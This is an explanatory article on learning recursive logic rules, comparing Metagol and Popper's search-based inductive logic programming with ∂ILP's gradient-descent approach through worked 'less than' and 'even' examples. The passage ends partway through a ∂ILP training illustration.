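# Learning recursive logic rules by gradient descent, compared with search-based inductive logic programming

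## Stating the problem as facts, examples and recursive rules

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces a small set of if-then rules, called a logic program. Together with known facts, these rules account for the examples a user supplies. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) credits Stephen Muggleton with founding the field in 1991. ILP systems can often learn from a handful of examples, and people can read and check the rules they produce.

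Most ILP systems search for rules by building candidate programs, testing them against the examples and discarding those that fail. Metagol and Popper, two recent systems, work roughly this way. Newer systems attach numerical weights to the possible rules and adjust the weights by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that reduces the error. Examples include ∂ILP, from *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017), and dNL-ILP, from *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (Payani and Fekri, 2019). Recursive rules, which refer to themselves, are especially hard to learn with either approach.

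### Atoms, rules and examples

A small task from Payani and Fekri will serve as the running example. A system must learn "less than" on the numbers 0 to 4, and all it knows about numbers is which one comes next:

inc(0,1), inc(1,2), inc(2,3), inc(3,4)

Each of these is an atom, which is a predicate (here inc, for "increment") applied to arguments. An argument is either a constant, such as 0, or a variable, which by convention starts with a capital letter. An atom is ground if it contains no variables, so inc(0,1) is ground and inc(A,B) is not.

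A rule, or clause, has a head atom on the left of an arrow and a body of one or more atoms on the right. The head is true whenever all the atoms in the body are true. A variable can stand for any constant, but it must stand for the same one throughout the rule.

An ILP problem consists of three sets of ground atoms: background facts, positive examples and negative examples. (Some systems also accept rules as background.) Here the background is the four inc facts. Writing lt for "less than", the positive examples are the ten atoms lt(a,b) in which a is smaller than b, and the negative examples are the other fifteen, among them lt(3,1) and lt(2,2). A set of rules is a solution if

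- the facts and rules together entail every positive example, and
- the facts and rules together entail no negative example.

To entail an atom is to make it true in every situation in which the facts and rules hold. Payani and Fekri give this solution:

```
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B)
lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C), inc(C,B)
```

The first rule makes A less than B if B comes directly after A. The second makes A less than B if A is less than some C and B comes directly after C. The second rule is recursive because its body uses the predicate it defines. It can derive an lt atom only from an existing one, so the first rule, the base case, supplies the initial lt atoms.

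This definition is still the standard starting point, and Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) state the problem in the same form in *ANDRE*. It is strict, so a single wrong label, such as lt(3,1) listed as a positive example, prevents the correct rules for "less than" from counting as a solution. Cropper and Dumančić note that most systems therefore relax the definition and look for rules that entail as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

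The definition is also too broad, because a program that only lists the ten positive examples satisfies it but cannot derive lt(4,5). Generality therefore has to come from a preference for short programs or from limits on what a rule may contain. ∂ILP, for instance, allows no constants in its rules, so it cannot produce such a list.

### Deriving the pairs by forward chaining

Forward chaining computes what a program entails. It starts from the facts, applies every rule in every possible way, adds the results to the facts and repeats until a round produces nothing new. The rounds for the running example are as follows.

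| Round | New atoms |
|---|---|
| 1 | lt(0,1), lt(1,2), lt(2,3), lt(3,4) |
| 2 | lt(0,2), lt(1,3), lt(2,4) |
| 3 | lt(0,3), lt(1,4) |
| 4 | lt(0,4) |
| 5 | none |

In round 1 only the base rule can apply, and it turns each inc fact into an lt atom. In round 2 the recursive rule, with A set to 0, C to 1 and B to 2, derives lt(0,2) from the fact inc(1,2) and the atom lt(0,1) produced in round 1. In round 3 it derives lt(0,3) from lt(0,2) and inc(2,3), with C set to 2 and B to 3. By round 4 the rules have derived all ten positive examples. They never derive a negative example, because every derivation goes up from A to B in steps of one.

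The process must stop here because there are only 25 possible lt atoms. Evans and Grefenstette ensure that the number of atoms is always finite by banning function symbols, which would let a rule build ever larger terms such as f(f(f(c))). Their system and dNL-ILP also fix the number of rounds in advance. With a limit of two rounds, the correct program would miss lt(0,3), lt(1,4) and lt(0,4), and a learner would score it as partly wrong.

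The number of rounds depends on how the program states the recursion. ∂ILP found a different recursive rule for the same relation:

```
lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C), lt(C,B)
```

This version joins two stretches of any length, so the longest stretch can double each round, and all ten pairs appear after three rounds. Both programs are solutions, and the definition does not rank them.

Backward chaining instead starts from a question such as lt(0,3), finds a rule whose head matches and then tries to prove the atoms in the body. The programming language Prolog works this way, and the order of the atoms in a body can affect whether it finishes. With the first program above, Prolog would never finish trying to prove the false atom lt(3,1), because the recursive rule immediately leads to another lt question, which leads to another, without end. Putting the inc atom first avoids the loop on these facts.

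### Why a fixed-length rule fails

Without recursion, the natural program for the numbers 0 to 4 needs one rule for each distance:

```
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B)
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), inc(C,B)
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), inc(C,D), inc(D,B)
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), inc(C,D), inc(D,E), inc(E,B)
```

If the background also includes the number 5, lt(0,5) needs a fifth rule. No fixed set of non-recursive rules works for number lines of every length. Suppose no rule body in a non-recursive program contains more than k inc atoms, and let a < b be two numbers on a long number line that are more than k apart and more than k from either end. If the atoms of a body link A to B, they fix the distance between them at k or less, so the rule cannot cover lt(a,b). If the atoms do not link A to B, they only test each number separately, for example whether it has a successor. Since a and b are both more than k from the ends, they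 get the same result on every such test, so a rule that covers lt(a,b) also covers lt(b,a), which is a negative example. Helper predicates do not change the argument, because without recursion we can replace each helper with its definition and get a longer body that still has a fixed length.

Cropper and Dumančić illustrate recursion with paths in a graph. Four rules cover paths of up to four edges, while two rules, one of them recursive, cover paths of every length. They add that most systems would need examples of each length to learn the four rules. Evans and Grefenstette give the example of a node that lies on a cycle, which first-order logic cannot define without some form of recursion because the cycle can be any length.

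Recursion also makes learning harder, because the two rules depend on each other. Many older systems took one positive example, built the most specific rule that entailed it and then generalised that rule. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, note that this procedure needs examples of both the base case and the recursive case, and so struggles when examples are few. A recursive rule derives nothing without its base case, so it can look worthless when a system evaluates it alone.

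### Given, learned and invented predicates

The facts define the predicate inc completely, and rules define lt. In the literature, predicates like inc are "extensional" and predicates like lt are "intensional", or more plainly, "given" and "learned". Forward chaining changes only the learned predicates.

Sometimes the given predicates and the target are not enough. Evans and Grefenstette ask for a definition of the even numbers from zero(0) and the successor facts succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on, where succ means the same as inc. One solution is

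```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X)
succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The predicate succ2, "plus two", occurs in neither the facts nor the examples, so the system had to introduce and define it. This is called predicate invention, and *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) still uses this example to explain it. The invented predicate is necessary here only because ∂ILP limits every rule body to two atoms. If three were allowed, the rule even(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y,Z), succ(Z,X) would make it unnecessary. Other invented predicates can also work. In another run of experiments, ∂ILP learned "even" through an invented predicate that meant "odd", with each defined in terms of the other. This is also recursion, although neither predicate appears in the body of its own rule.

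A helper predicate can also shorten a program. Defining grandparent using only mother and father takes four rules, but with an invented predicate equivalent to "parent", it takes only three.

Invented predicates are hard to learn because no example shows directly what they should be true of. The learner must judge an invented predicate by its effect on the target, and the user or the system must first decide how many arguments it has. Cropper and colleagues report that most systems that can invent predicates need the user to specify such details or to supply patterns that narrow the choice. The problem remains open. *ADVENT* (2026), which tries large language models as a source of helper predicates, ranks it among the most critical challenges in ILP.

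### Grounding

Neural networks take fixed-length lists of numbers, so differentiable systems convert rules with variables into that form by grounding, which replaces the variables with every possible constant. With five constants, inc and lt each have 25 ground atoms, so a list of 50 truth values describes the system's full state for the example at a given moment. The rules are grounded too. To evaluate lt(0,2) under the recursive rule, the system includes all five values of C in the calculation, although only C = 1 succeeds.

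The list grows quickly, since a hundred constants give 10,000 atoms for each two-argument predicate and a million ground versions of the recursive rule alone. Grounding can produce even more facts for lists and other compound data. Cropper and Dumančić calculate that grounding the permutation relation over the 128 ASCII characters would take 128! facts. This limits training, but once a system has found the two rules for lt, anyone can run them on larger numbers.

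### Language bias

A system's language bias is everything the user fixes in advance about which programs it may consider. Some bias is unavoidable, as the running example shows. If the recursive rule may use the variables A, B and C, there are nine ways to fill the two arguments of inc and nine for lt, which makes 18 possible body atoms. Any subset of these could be the body, so this one rule has 2^18, or 262,144, candidates. Requiring exactly two different atoms cuts the number to 153. Adding another given predicate with two arguments would raise the unrestricted count to 2^27, about 134 million.

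Systems express their bias in different ways. In Metagol, the user supplies metarules, which are rule patterns with fixed variables and open predicate names. ∂ILP uses looser rule templates, which set the number of extra variables and whether learned predicates may appear in the body. In dNL-ILP, the user mainly sets the number of rules and variables, and the system gives each possible atom a membership weight for how far it belongs to the rule. These choices all involve a trade-off that Cropper and Dumančić describe: a weak bias can leave too many programs to search, but a strong one may exclude the right program. For example, Metagol cannot learn a recursive program if the user supplies no recursive metarule.

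A system does not need a special pattern for recursion, though. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel, 2026) uses one general form of rule, with two body atoms and three variables, and lets the target predicate fill either place in the body, so some of the possible rules are recursive. If inc were the only other predicate, this form would allow 324 rules, among them lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), lt(C,B). Much of the guidance comes instead from a person, who designs a sequence of easier tasks that provide the helper predicates later tasks need.

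### Truth values between 0 and 1

Search-based systems usually treat an atom as true or false and a rule as in or out. Gradient descent needs intermediate values, so differentiable systems give each atom a number between 0 and 1 and replace the logical connectives with arithmetic:

- "x and y" becomes xy
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, the probabilistic sum
- "not x" becomes 1 − x

These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, and give intermediate values when x and y are between 0 and 1. Suppose lt(0,1) has the value 0.8 partway through training, and inc(1,2) is a fact with the value 1. The body of the recursive rule then has the value 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If lt(0,2) already had the value 0.3, the rule raises it to 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.86.

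These formulas are smooth, so a small change in the weight of a rule or atom makes a small, calculable change in the value of lt(0,3), and therefore in the error on the examples. Gradient descent uses this to adjust all the weights at once in the direction that reduces the error. If rules could only be fully on or off, there would be no gradient to provide that direction.

The main alternative to the product and probabilistic sum is to take the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The two choices differ most over long recursive derivations. If each of the four inc facts had the value 0.9, the product would give lt(0,4) the value 0.9^4, about 0.66, while the minimum would keep it at 0.9. The probabilistic sum raises values when a conclusion is derived repeatedly. If forward chaining derives the same conclusion with the value 0.5 in three successive rounds, the total rises from 0.5 to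 0.75 and then to 0.875 without any new evidence, while the maximum stays at 0.5.

Minimum and maximum have their own drawback in training, because the error signal reaches only the smallest or largest input. Evans and Grefenstette chose the product for "and" for this reason, and tested it on 20 tasks with 200 random sets of starting weights each. The product matched or beat the minimum on 19 tasks. On "even" with the helper "odd", 100% of runs succeeded with the product and 44% with the minimum. The exception was learning multiples of five, where the minimum succeeded in 35% of runs and the product in 14%.

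Those tasks used facts that were plainly true or false. Sharifi and colleagues argue that the product works less well when the inputs are uncertain, because multiplying many values below 1 pushes both the result and its gradient towards zero. Their system replaces the strict minimum with a weighted average that heavily favours the smallest value, so the other inputs still receive some gradient.

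## Solving it by search with Metagol and Popper

Metagol builds a program while it tries to prove the examples. Popper generates whole programs, tests them and uses each failure to narrow its search. Both can learn recursive rules, but Metagol's user has to supply the form of the recursion, while Popper's user only has to limit the size of the program.

### How Metagol builds a program from a proof

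Metagol's basic version is less than 100 lines of Prolog. It works backwards from a positive example, as Prolog does when it answers a question, except that it may add new clauses to complete a proof. Cropper and Dumančić describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Pick a positive example and try to prove it from the background or from clauses already in the program.
2. If that fails, choose a metarule whose head fits the atom, fill in its open predicate names, and try to prove the atoms in its body in the same way.
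3. When every positive example has a proof, test the program on the negative examples. If the program entails one of them, return to an earlier choice and try another.

Metagol also limits the number of clauses. It looks for a program with one clause, then two, and so on. With a limit of d clauses, it can invent up to d − 1 predicates, which it names after the target.

The "even" task from the previous section shows the procedure at work. Evans and Grefenstette list three metarules for it:

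```
base:       P(A) ← Q(A)
recursive:  P(A) ← Q(B,A), P(B)
invented:   P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), Q(C,B)
```

P and Q stand for predicates that Metagol has to choose. Suppose the background contains zero(0) and the successor facts, the positive examples are even(0), even(2), even(4) and even(6), and the negative examples are even(1), even(3) and even(5).

When limited to one clause, Metagol can prove even(0) by filling in the base metarule to get even(A) ← zero(A). It then has no clause left for even(2), so it raises the limit to two.

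With two clauses, Metagol can add even(A) ← succ(B,A), even(B) from the recursive metarule. To prove even(2), it must now prove even(1). The same clause reduces even(1) to even(0), which the base clause proves. The program proves every positive example, but it also proves even(1), a negative example. Metagol backtracks and finds that no other pair of clauses works.

With three clauses, Metagol can put an invented predicate, even_1, in place of succ. To prove even(2), it needs some B for which even_1(B,2) and even(B) hold. It proves even_1(0,2) by filling in the third metarule with succ, and it already has a proof of even(0). The result is

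```
even(A) ← zero(A)
even(A) ← even_1(B,A), even(B)
even_1(A,B) ← succ(A,C), succ(C,B)
```

This program also proves even(4) and even(6). It cannot prove even(1), because no number lies two steps below 1, so it cannot prove even(3) or even(5) either. Metagol returns this program, in which the invented predicate even_1 is the "plus two" helper from the previous section.

### What the metarules settle in advance

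In this run, the recursive metarule supplied the form of the recursion, so Metagol did not discover it. In the metarule, the head predicate P appears again in the body, applied to a different variable B, and some relation Q links B to A. Once P is "even", Metagol only has to choose whether Q is succ or an invented predicate.

Evans and Grefenstette make this comparison with their own system. For the same rule, the ∂ILP template specifies only that the body has one extra variable and at least one learned predicate. With the predicates zero, succ, even and one invented two-argument predicate, 57 different two-atom bodies fit the template before any pruning, while the metarule allows two.

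These three metarules also exclude some correct programs. Metagol cannot use them to find ∂ILP's version of "even" that relies on "odd", because the recursive metarule requires the same predicate in the head and the body.

The form of a metarule can also determine whether a proof ends. For "less than", the recursive metarule P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), P(C,B) avoids the endless loop described in the previous section because it puts the recursive atom last. Other combinations of metarules and background knowledge can run forever. Cropper and Morel (2020) tested Metagol on ten list tasks in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, the paper that introduced Popper. They had to remove the "increment" relation from nine of them because, with it, Metagol recursed infinitely on almost every problem.

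### How many programs the metarules allow

A simple count gives an upper bound on Metagol's search space. Suppose there are p predicate names, including invented ones, and m metarules with at most k open names each. Each metarule then gives at most p^k clauses, so there are at most m × p^k clauses in total. A program of n clauses is one of at most

(m × p^k)^n

possibilities. For "even" with three clauses, the names are zero, succ, even and two invented predicates, so p = 5. There are three metarules with two open names each, which makes 3 × 25 = 75 clauses and 75^3 = 421,875 programs. The true number is lower, because the bound includes clauses with the wrong number of arguments and counts the same clauses again in a different order.

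The bound grows fastest with the number of clauses. If Metagol needed a fourth clause, and so a third invented name, the bound would rise to 108^4, or about 136 million. Ten irrelevant background predicates would raise the three-clause bound to about 308 million. Metagol does not have to try all of these, because it keeps only clauses that help to prove the example at hand. But it does not record the clauses that fail. Cropper and Morel point out that it retries them at each new depth, and sometimes several times at the same depth.

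### Which metarules are enough

Each extra metarule enlarges the search space, so a user wants a small set that can still express every program of interest. Predicate invention allows a smaller set. For example, Metagol doesn't need a metarule with three linked body atoms, P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,D), S(D,B), if it has the "chain" metarule P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B). It can apply the chain metarule once to define a new predicate from two of the atoms, and again to combine that predicate with the third.

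However, the program now has two clauses where one would do. With ten predicate names, the long metarule allows 10^4 = 10,000 clauses, while two chain clauses and one invented name allow 11^6, or about 1.8 million, combinations. A minimal set of metarules is therefore not always the fastest to search.

Cropper and Morel note that no finite set of metarules can completely cover the rules in which predicates have one or two arguments and every variable occurs at least twice, though the list of short metarules they gave Metagol in their experiments comes close. Cropper and Dumančić describe the research on universal sets of metarules as preliminary and mostly confined to two-argument predicates, and they consider Metagol unsuitable for problems whose predicates have more arguments. In their 2021 review with Evans and Muggleton, they add that there is little work on choosing metarules for a particular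 task. In practice, the user has to know roughly what form the solution will take.

### How Popper learns from failed programs

The user gives Popper the predicates that may appear in heads and in bodies, and sets a maximum number of variables per rule, atoms per body and rules per program. Popper then repeatedly generates a program within these limits, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into constraints that rule out related programs. It starts with the smallest programs, measuring size by the total number of atoms, including heads.

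What a failure rules out depends on how the program failed.

| Result of the test | What Popper rules out |
|---|---|
| The program entails a negative example | Its generalisations, such as the same rules plus any others |
| The program misses a positive example | Its specialisations, such as the same rules with extra body atoms |
| The program entails no positive example | Its specialisations, and every non-recursive program that contains it or a specialisation of it |

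The first two rows hold because adding a rule can only add conclusions, and adding a body atom can only remove them. Adding rules therefore cannot repair a program that derives something false.

On the "less than" task, one of the first candidates is lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B). It entails only four of the ten positive examples, so Popper rules out stricter versions of it, such as lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B), inc(B,C). It entails no negative examples, so programs that add a second rule remain available. Another early candidate, lt(A,B) ← inc(B,A), entails the negative example lt(1,0), so Popper discards every program that contains this rule. After exhausting the programs with two, three and four atoms, Popper reaches those with five, which include the correct pair of rules, one of them recursive.

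Popper compares the text of programs to decide whether one is more general than another. One rule generalises another if substituting for its variables can make all its atoms occur in the other. This test misses some logical relationships, but it always finishes, whereas no algorithm can decide in every case whether one clause entails another.

Small programs rule out the most when they fail, because more programs contain one given atom than contain three. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) gives this as part of the reason Popper searches by size. The paper also uses failed fragments of programs, including fragments that Popper would never propose, such as droplast(A,B) ← empty(A), in which B does not appear in the body. Because this fragment is so short, its failure rules out many longer rules.

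Cropper and Morel measured the effect of the constraints by comparing Popper with a version that only avoided trying the same rules twice. In one task, the systems had to learn which buttons a player must press to win. With 20 buttons to choose from and a minute per task, the version without constraints could learn rules with up to three buttons, while Popper learned rules with ten, the most tested. In another task, the systems had to learn a recursive strategy for a robot, which was to keep moving up until it reached the top row. Popper was about 40 times faster on average in that task.

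### How answer set programming holds the constraints

Popper generates programs with answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, a programmer describes which atoms may be true and which combinations must not occur, and a solver looks for a set of atoms that satisfies the description. Such a set is an "answer set". In Popper's description, each answer set stands for one logic program. The recursive solution for "less than" looks like this:

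```
head_literal(0,lt,2,(0,1))
body_literal(0,inc,2,(0,1))
head_literal(1,lt,2,(0,1))
body_literal(1,inc,2,(0,2))
body_literal(1,lt,2,(2,1))
```

Each line gives the rule number, the predicate, its number of arguments and its variables, with 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Rule 0 is lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B), and rule 1 is lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), lt(C,B).

A constraint is a pattern of such lines that no answer set may contain. When lt(A,B) ← inc(B,A) fails, Popper adds a constraint against any program with a rule of this exact form. The constraint leaves the rule number and variable numbers open, so it applies wherever the rule appears and however its variables are named. The solver, Clingo, keeps running between rounds, so Popper needs to add only the new constraints, and Clingo does not revisit programs it has already considered.

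ASP solvers normally ground everything they work on, which would be impossible for lists or large numbers. Popper avoids this problem by using ASP only to write programs and running them in Prolog, so the ASP solver never handles the constants in the data.

### Recursion and programs that never finish

Popper's built-in constraints require a recursive program to have at least two rules, including at least one that is not recursive, so that it has a base case.

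The last row of the table above also makes an exception for recursion. Cropper and Morel explain why with a program that finds the last element of a list. In its base case, the first element is the last if nothing follows it. If all the examples are long lists, this rule alone entails none of them, but the program still needs it because the recursive rule shortens the list until the base case applies. Popper may therefore discard such a rule from non-recursive programs but has to keep it available for recursive ones. This is also why Popper, unlike many older systems, does not need separate examples of the base case.

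Some candidate programs never finish running. For example, the program with the rule lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C), inc(C,B) is logically correct, but Prolog loops on it (see the previous section). Popper stops any program that exceeds a time limit. The user can also forbid rules that begin with a recursive call, or predicates that call each other.

### Why Popper needs limits instead of metarules

Popper searches over every arrangement of variables within its limits, so the user does not have to guess the form of the recursive rule. It can also handle predicates with any number of arguments. Its search space is therefore larger, and would be infinite without the limits.

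Cropper and Morel prove a bound for it. Let h and b be the numbers of predicates allowed in heads and bodies, a the largest number of arguments, v the number of variables, m the maximum number of body atoms and n the maximum number of rules. There are h × v^a possible heads and b × v^a possible body atoms. Writing C(x,i) for the number of ways to choose i things from x, the number of possible rules is

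N = h × v^a × [C(b × v^a, 1) + … + C(b × v^a, m)]

and the number of programs is at most C(N,1) + … + C(N,n).

For "less than", lt may appear in rule heads, and both inc and lt may appear in bodies. With three variables there are 9 possible heads. A body is either one of the 18 possible atoms or one of the 153 pairs of them counted in the previous section, so there are 9 × (18 + 153) = 1,539 rules. These rules form 1,185,030 programs with at most two rules. Adding a fourth variable raises that number to 35,688,576, about thirty times as many. Allowing only two variables would keep the space small but exclude the recursive rule, which needs three.

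### What the search guarantees

Cropper and Morel prove that if Popper's search space contains a solution, Popper returns one with the fewest atoms. This holds because Popper tries programs in order of size and its constraints never remove a smallest solution. If the space contains no solution, Popper eventually exhausts it and reports failure, which proves that no program within the chosen limits fits the examples.

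The proof assumes that every program in the space terminates. In practice Popper relies on its time limit, so a correct program that runs too long counts as a failure. The proof also requires correct labels, although later versions of Popper can handle errors in them.

Metagol also guarantees a smallest program, but it measures size in clauses and considers only instances of its metarules, so its smallest program can differ from Popper's. Metagol's program for "even" has three clauses and eight atoms. The original Popper could not invent predicates, but if allowed three body atoms per clause, it could learn the definition of "even" that needs no helper predicate, which has two clauses and six atoms.

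A smallest program is not always the intended one. Suppose the "less than" examples cover only the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The non-recursive program

```
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B)
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), inc(C,B)
```

fits them all and has five atoms, exactly as many as the recursive program. Popper could return either. Adding the number 3 settles the matter, because the non-recursive program then needs a third rule and nine atoms in total. The preference for small programs leads to recursion only when the examples contain long enough chains.

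### Pruning the search space further

Many programs derive exactly the same atoms, so the number of programs overstates the number of real alternatives. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 40 candidate clauses about Renaissance families in Florence form 2^40 programs, or about 1.1 trillion, with only 4,104 different sets of consequences. A solver that could recognise duplicates with little computation would have far less to search, and two recent additions to Popper remove some duplicates.

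One addition deals with rules that differ only in the names of their variables. These two rules both say that B is three steps above A:

```
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), inc(C,D), inc(D,B)
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,D), inc(D,C), inc(C,B)
```

A rule with k variables that appear only in the body can have up to k! such versions. Recognising all of them is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, a problem for which no fast general method is known. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) therefore uses a faster test that catches only some duplicates. The test puts the variables in alphabetical order and looks for body atoms that skip one. In the second rule above, inc(A,D) skips C, and no atom earlier in the ordering contains C, so Popper discards the rule but keeps the first one. The paper proves that at least one version of every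 rule survives. In its best case, the time fell from over an hour to 17 seconds.

The other addition, a program called Shrinker, removes pointless rules before Popper starts. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, illustrate the need for it with eight simple predicates about lists and numbers. Rules with at most four atoms and four variables already number at least 3,183,545. Shrinker examines the background facts and looks for four kinds of rule to exclude:

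- rules whose body can never be true, such as one containing inc(A,B) and inc(B,A)
- rules with an atom that others imply, such as "A is an integer" next to "A is odd"
- rules that repeat a relation needlessly, such as one containing inc(A,B) and inc(A,C), since a number has only one successor
- rules with an atom that is always true, such as "list A has some length"

Shrinker does not use the examples, so its results can be reused for other tasks with the same background knowledge. In the best case, ten seconds of preparation cut learning time from over ten hours to two seconds.

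The proofs that Shrinker is safe do not fully cover recursive programs. Cropper and colleagues prove that removing impossible rules is always safe, but their proofs for the other three kinds assume that the predicate in the rule's head appears in no rule body. Neither rule of the "less than" program meets that condition. This is probably harmless when the redundant atom uses a given predicate such as inc. Whether that atom is true does not depend on the learned rules, so the rule derives the same conclusions without it.

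Newer versions of Popper have a fourth stage, called "combine". Popper saves each program that entails at least one positive example and no negative ones, then looks for the smallest union of saved programs that covers all the positive examples. This helps most when the rules work independently. Popper can save the base rule for "less than", but the recursive rule derives nothing alone, so Popper still has to generate the two together.

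Recent work builds on Popper rather than Metagol. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used Popper to learn how a simulated robot should stack blocks. Popper learned a recursive definition of a tower from towers of two and three blocks, and the robot could then build a four-block tower. Popper needed 166 examples on average to learn the recursive definition exactly, compared with 40 and 37 for the two non-recursive rules in the same task. When the researchers chose the examples by hand, 50 were enough for the recursive definition.

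Borys and Stepanova had to divide the task into these three parts themselves and choose the permitted predicates for each. They warn that Popper may not find a solution in a reasonable time if it has extensive background knowledge, or if recursion or predicate invention is enabled.

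## Weighting candidate clauses with ∂ILP

Like a search-based system, ∂ILP starts by generating clauses, listing every one that fits the user's template. If the template is suitable, the list contains the right clauses before learning starts. Metagol and Popper try combinations of clauses one after another, whereas ∂ILP runs all the combinations at once, gives each a weight, and uses gradient descent to shift the weight towards those that explain the examples.

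### From switches to weights

Some earlier ILP systems give every clause in a fixed list an on/off switch. They then use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false settings that meet a set of conditions, to find settings where the clauses that are on entail every positive example and no negative one. Evans and Grefenstette keep this formulation but replace the switches with continuous weights. Tiwari and colleagues compare the result to a neural network, with the list of clauses as the architecture and forward chaining as the computation that turns the weights into predictions.

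### What the user specifies

A rule template sets the number of extra variables (those in the body but not in the head) and whether the body may use learned predicates. The user writes two rule templates for each learned predicate, one for each of its clauses, and also chooses

- how many invented predicates there are, and how many arguments each has
- T, the number of rounds of forward chaining.

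∂ILP then generates every clause that fits. Each clause has exactly two body atoms, so a clause that needs only one repeats it, as in lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B), inc(A,B). Each predicate has at most two clauses. Any program that exceeds these limits can be rewritten to meet them by adding invented predicates. For example, if p has three clauses, we can keep one, replace the other two with p(A,B) ← q(A,B), and use those two to define q.

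Clauses in ∂ILP also cannot contain constants, so for a task that depends on the number 0, the user must supply a predicate such as zero, with the fact zero(0). Predicates can have at most two arguments, because predicates with more arguments would take too much memory.

∂ILP removes a clause from the list if

- a variable in the head does not appear in the body
- the head atom also appears in the body
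- another clause has the same body atoms in a different order
- the body uses a learned predicate and the template forbids it.

Later users have had to adapt this procedure. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Fraud Detection* (2024) adds a stricter ban on circular definitions, which applies to both clauses of a predicate together. In the experiments in *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), ∂ILP had to choose from short lists of specific rules, which a template cannot express. The researchers therefore had to filter the generated clauses and treat each candidate rule as a given predicate with values computed in advance. This makes templates awkward for a user who already knows a lot about the answer.

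### The 464 definitions of "less than"

Evans and Grefenstette illustrate the method with a chain of four constants, which is the "less than" task with different symbols. Using the numbers 0 to 3, the background facts are inc(0,1), inc(1,2) and inc(2,3). The task has six positive and ten negative examples, and it uses three rounds of forward chaining and no invented predicates.

The template for the base clause allows no extra variables and no learned predicates. Its body can therefore use four atoms: inc(A,A), inc(A,B), inc(B,A) and inc(B,B). There are ten ways to choose two of these, allowing repeats. Two of the ten omit A or B, so eight clauses remain.

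The template for the recursive clause has one extra variable, C, and requires at least one learned predicate in the body. There are now nine possible inc atoms but only eight lt atoms, because lt(A,B) is the head and cannot appear in the body. After pruning, 58 clauses remain, of which 41 combine an inc atom with an lt atom and 17 use two lt atoms.

A complete definition takes one clause from each list, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 candidate definitions. Only three of them solve the task. All three have inc(A,B) as the base clause, and their recursive clauses are

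```
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), lt(C,B)
lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C), inc(C,B)
lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C), lt(C,B)
```

This template already commits the user to a program with one non-recursive and one recursive clause. The first list guarantees a base case, and all 58 clauses in the second list are recursive because lt is the only learned predicate. ∂ILP still has to find which predicates to combine in the recursion and how the variables link them. Evans and Grefenstette's general definition of a template permits learned predicates in the second clause but doesn't require them, which would add 26 non-recursive clauses to the second list.

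A search program could test all 464 definitions, as Magiera and colleagues do with their own list of two-atom rules. ∂ILP instead keeps all 464 as weighted candidates throughout training.

### How the weights produce a prediction

For "less than", the weights form a table with 8 rows and 58 columns, one number for each pair of clauses. ∂ILP computes a prediction and its error as follows:

1. Turn the weights into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^w for each pair by the sum of e^w over all pairs. The 464 probabilities add up to 1.
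2. Apply each clause once to the current truth values. The value of a body is the product of its two atoms. If there is an extra variable, take the maximum over all its possible values.
3. For each pair of clauses, take the larger of the two results for each atom.
4. Average the results of all the pairs, using the probabilities from step 1.
5. Combine the average with the previous truth values by the probabilistic sum.
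6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been T rounds, then compare the final values with the labels.

If all the weights are equal, each pair has a probability of about 0.002. Raising one weight by 5 gives that pair a probability of 0.24, and raising it by 10 instead gives it 0.98. Because softmax probabilities sum to 1, one pair can gain probability only if others lose it.

Before training, ∂ILP lists which pairs of ground atoms could prove each conclusion. For lt(0,2) and the body inc(A,C), lt(C,B), for example, the list includes inc(0,1) with lt(1,2). In step 2, the system then only has to look up the atoms' current values instead of searching for matching atoms each time. These lists grow quickly with the number of constants. *XLOG* (2026) describes an engine for graphics processors that uses sparse bitmasks to avoid building the full tables.

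The comparison in step 6 uses cross-entropy loss. If p is the predicted value of an example and y is its label, 1 for positive or 0 for negative, the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A confident wrong answer increases the loss far more than an uncertain one. ∂ILP averages the loss over the examples and calculates how this average would change with each weight. It can do this because every operation between the weights and the loss is differentiable, including the repeated rounds of inference.

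A mixture of two definitions shows what happens during training. Suppose a correct pair has a probability of 0.8, with inc(A,B) as its base clause and inc(A,C), lt(C,B) as its recursive one. The other 0.2 belongs to a pair with the same base clause and a useless second clause, lt(A,B) ← inc(A,A), lt(B,A). This clause never applies, because no number comes directly after itself. The truth values develop as follows:

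| Atoms | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lt(0,1), lt(1,2), lt(2,3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lt(0,2), lt(1,3) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| lt(0,3) | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

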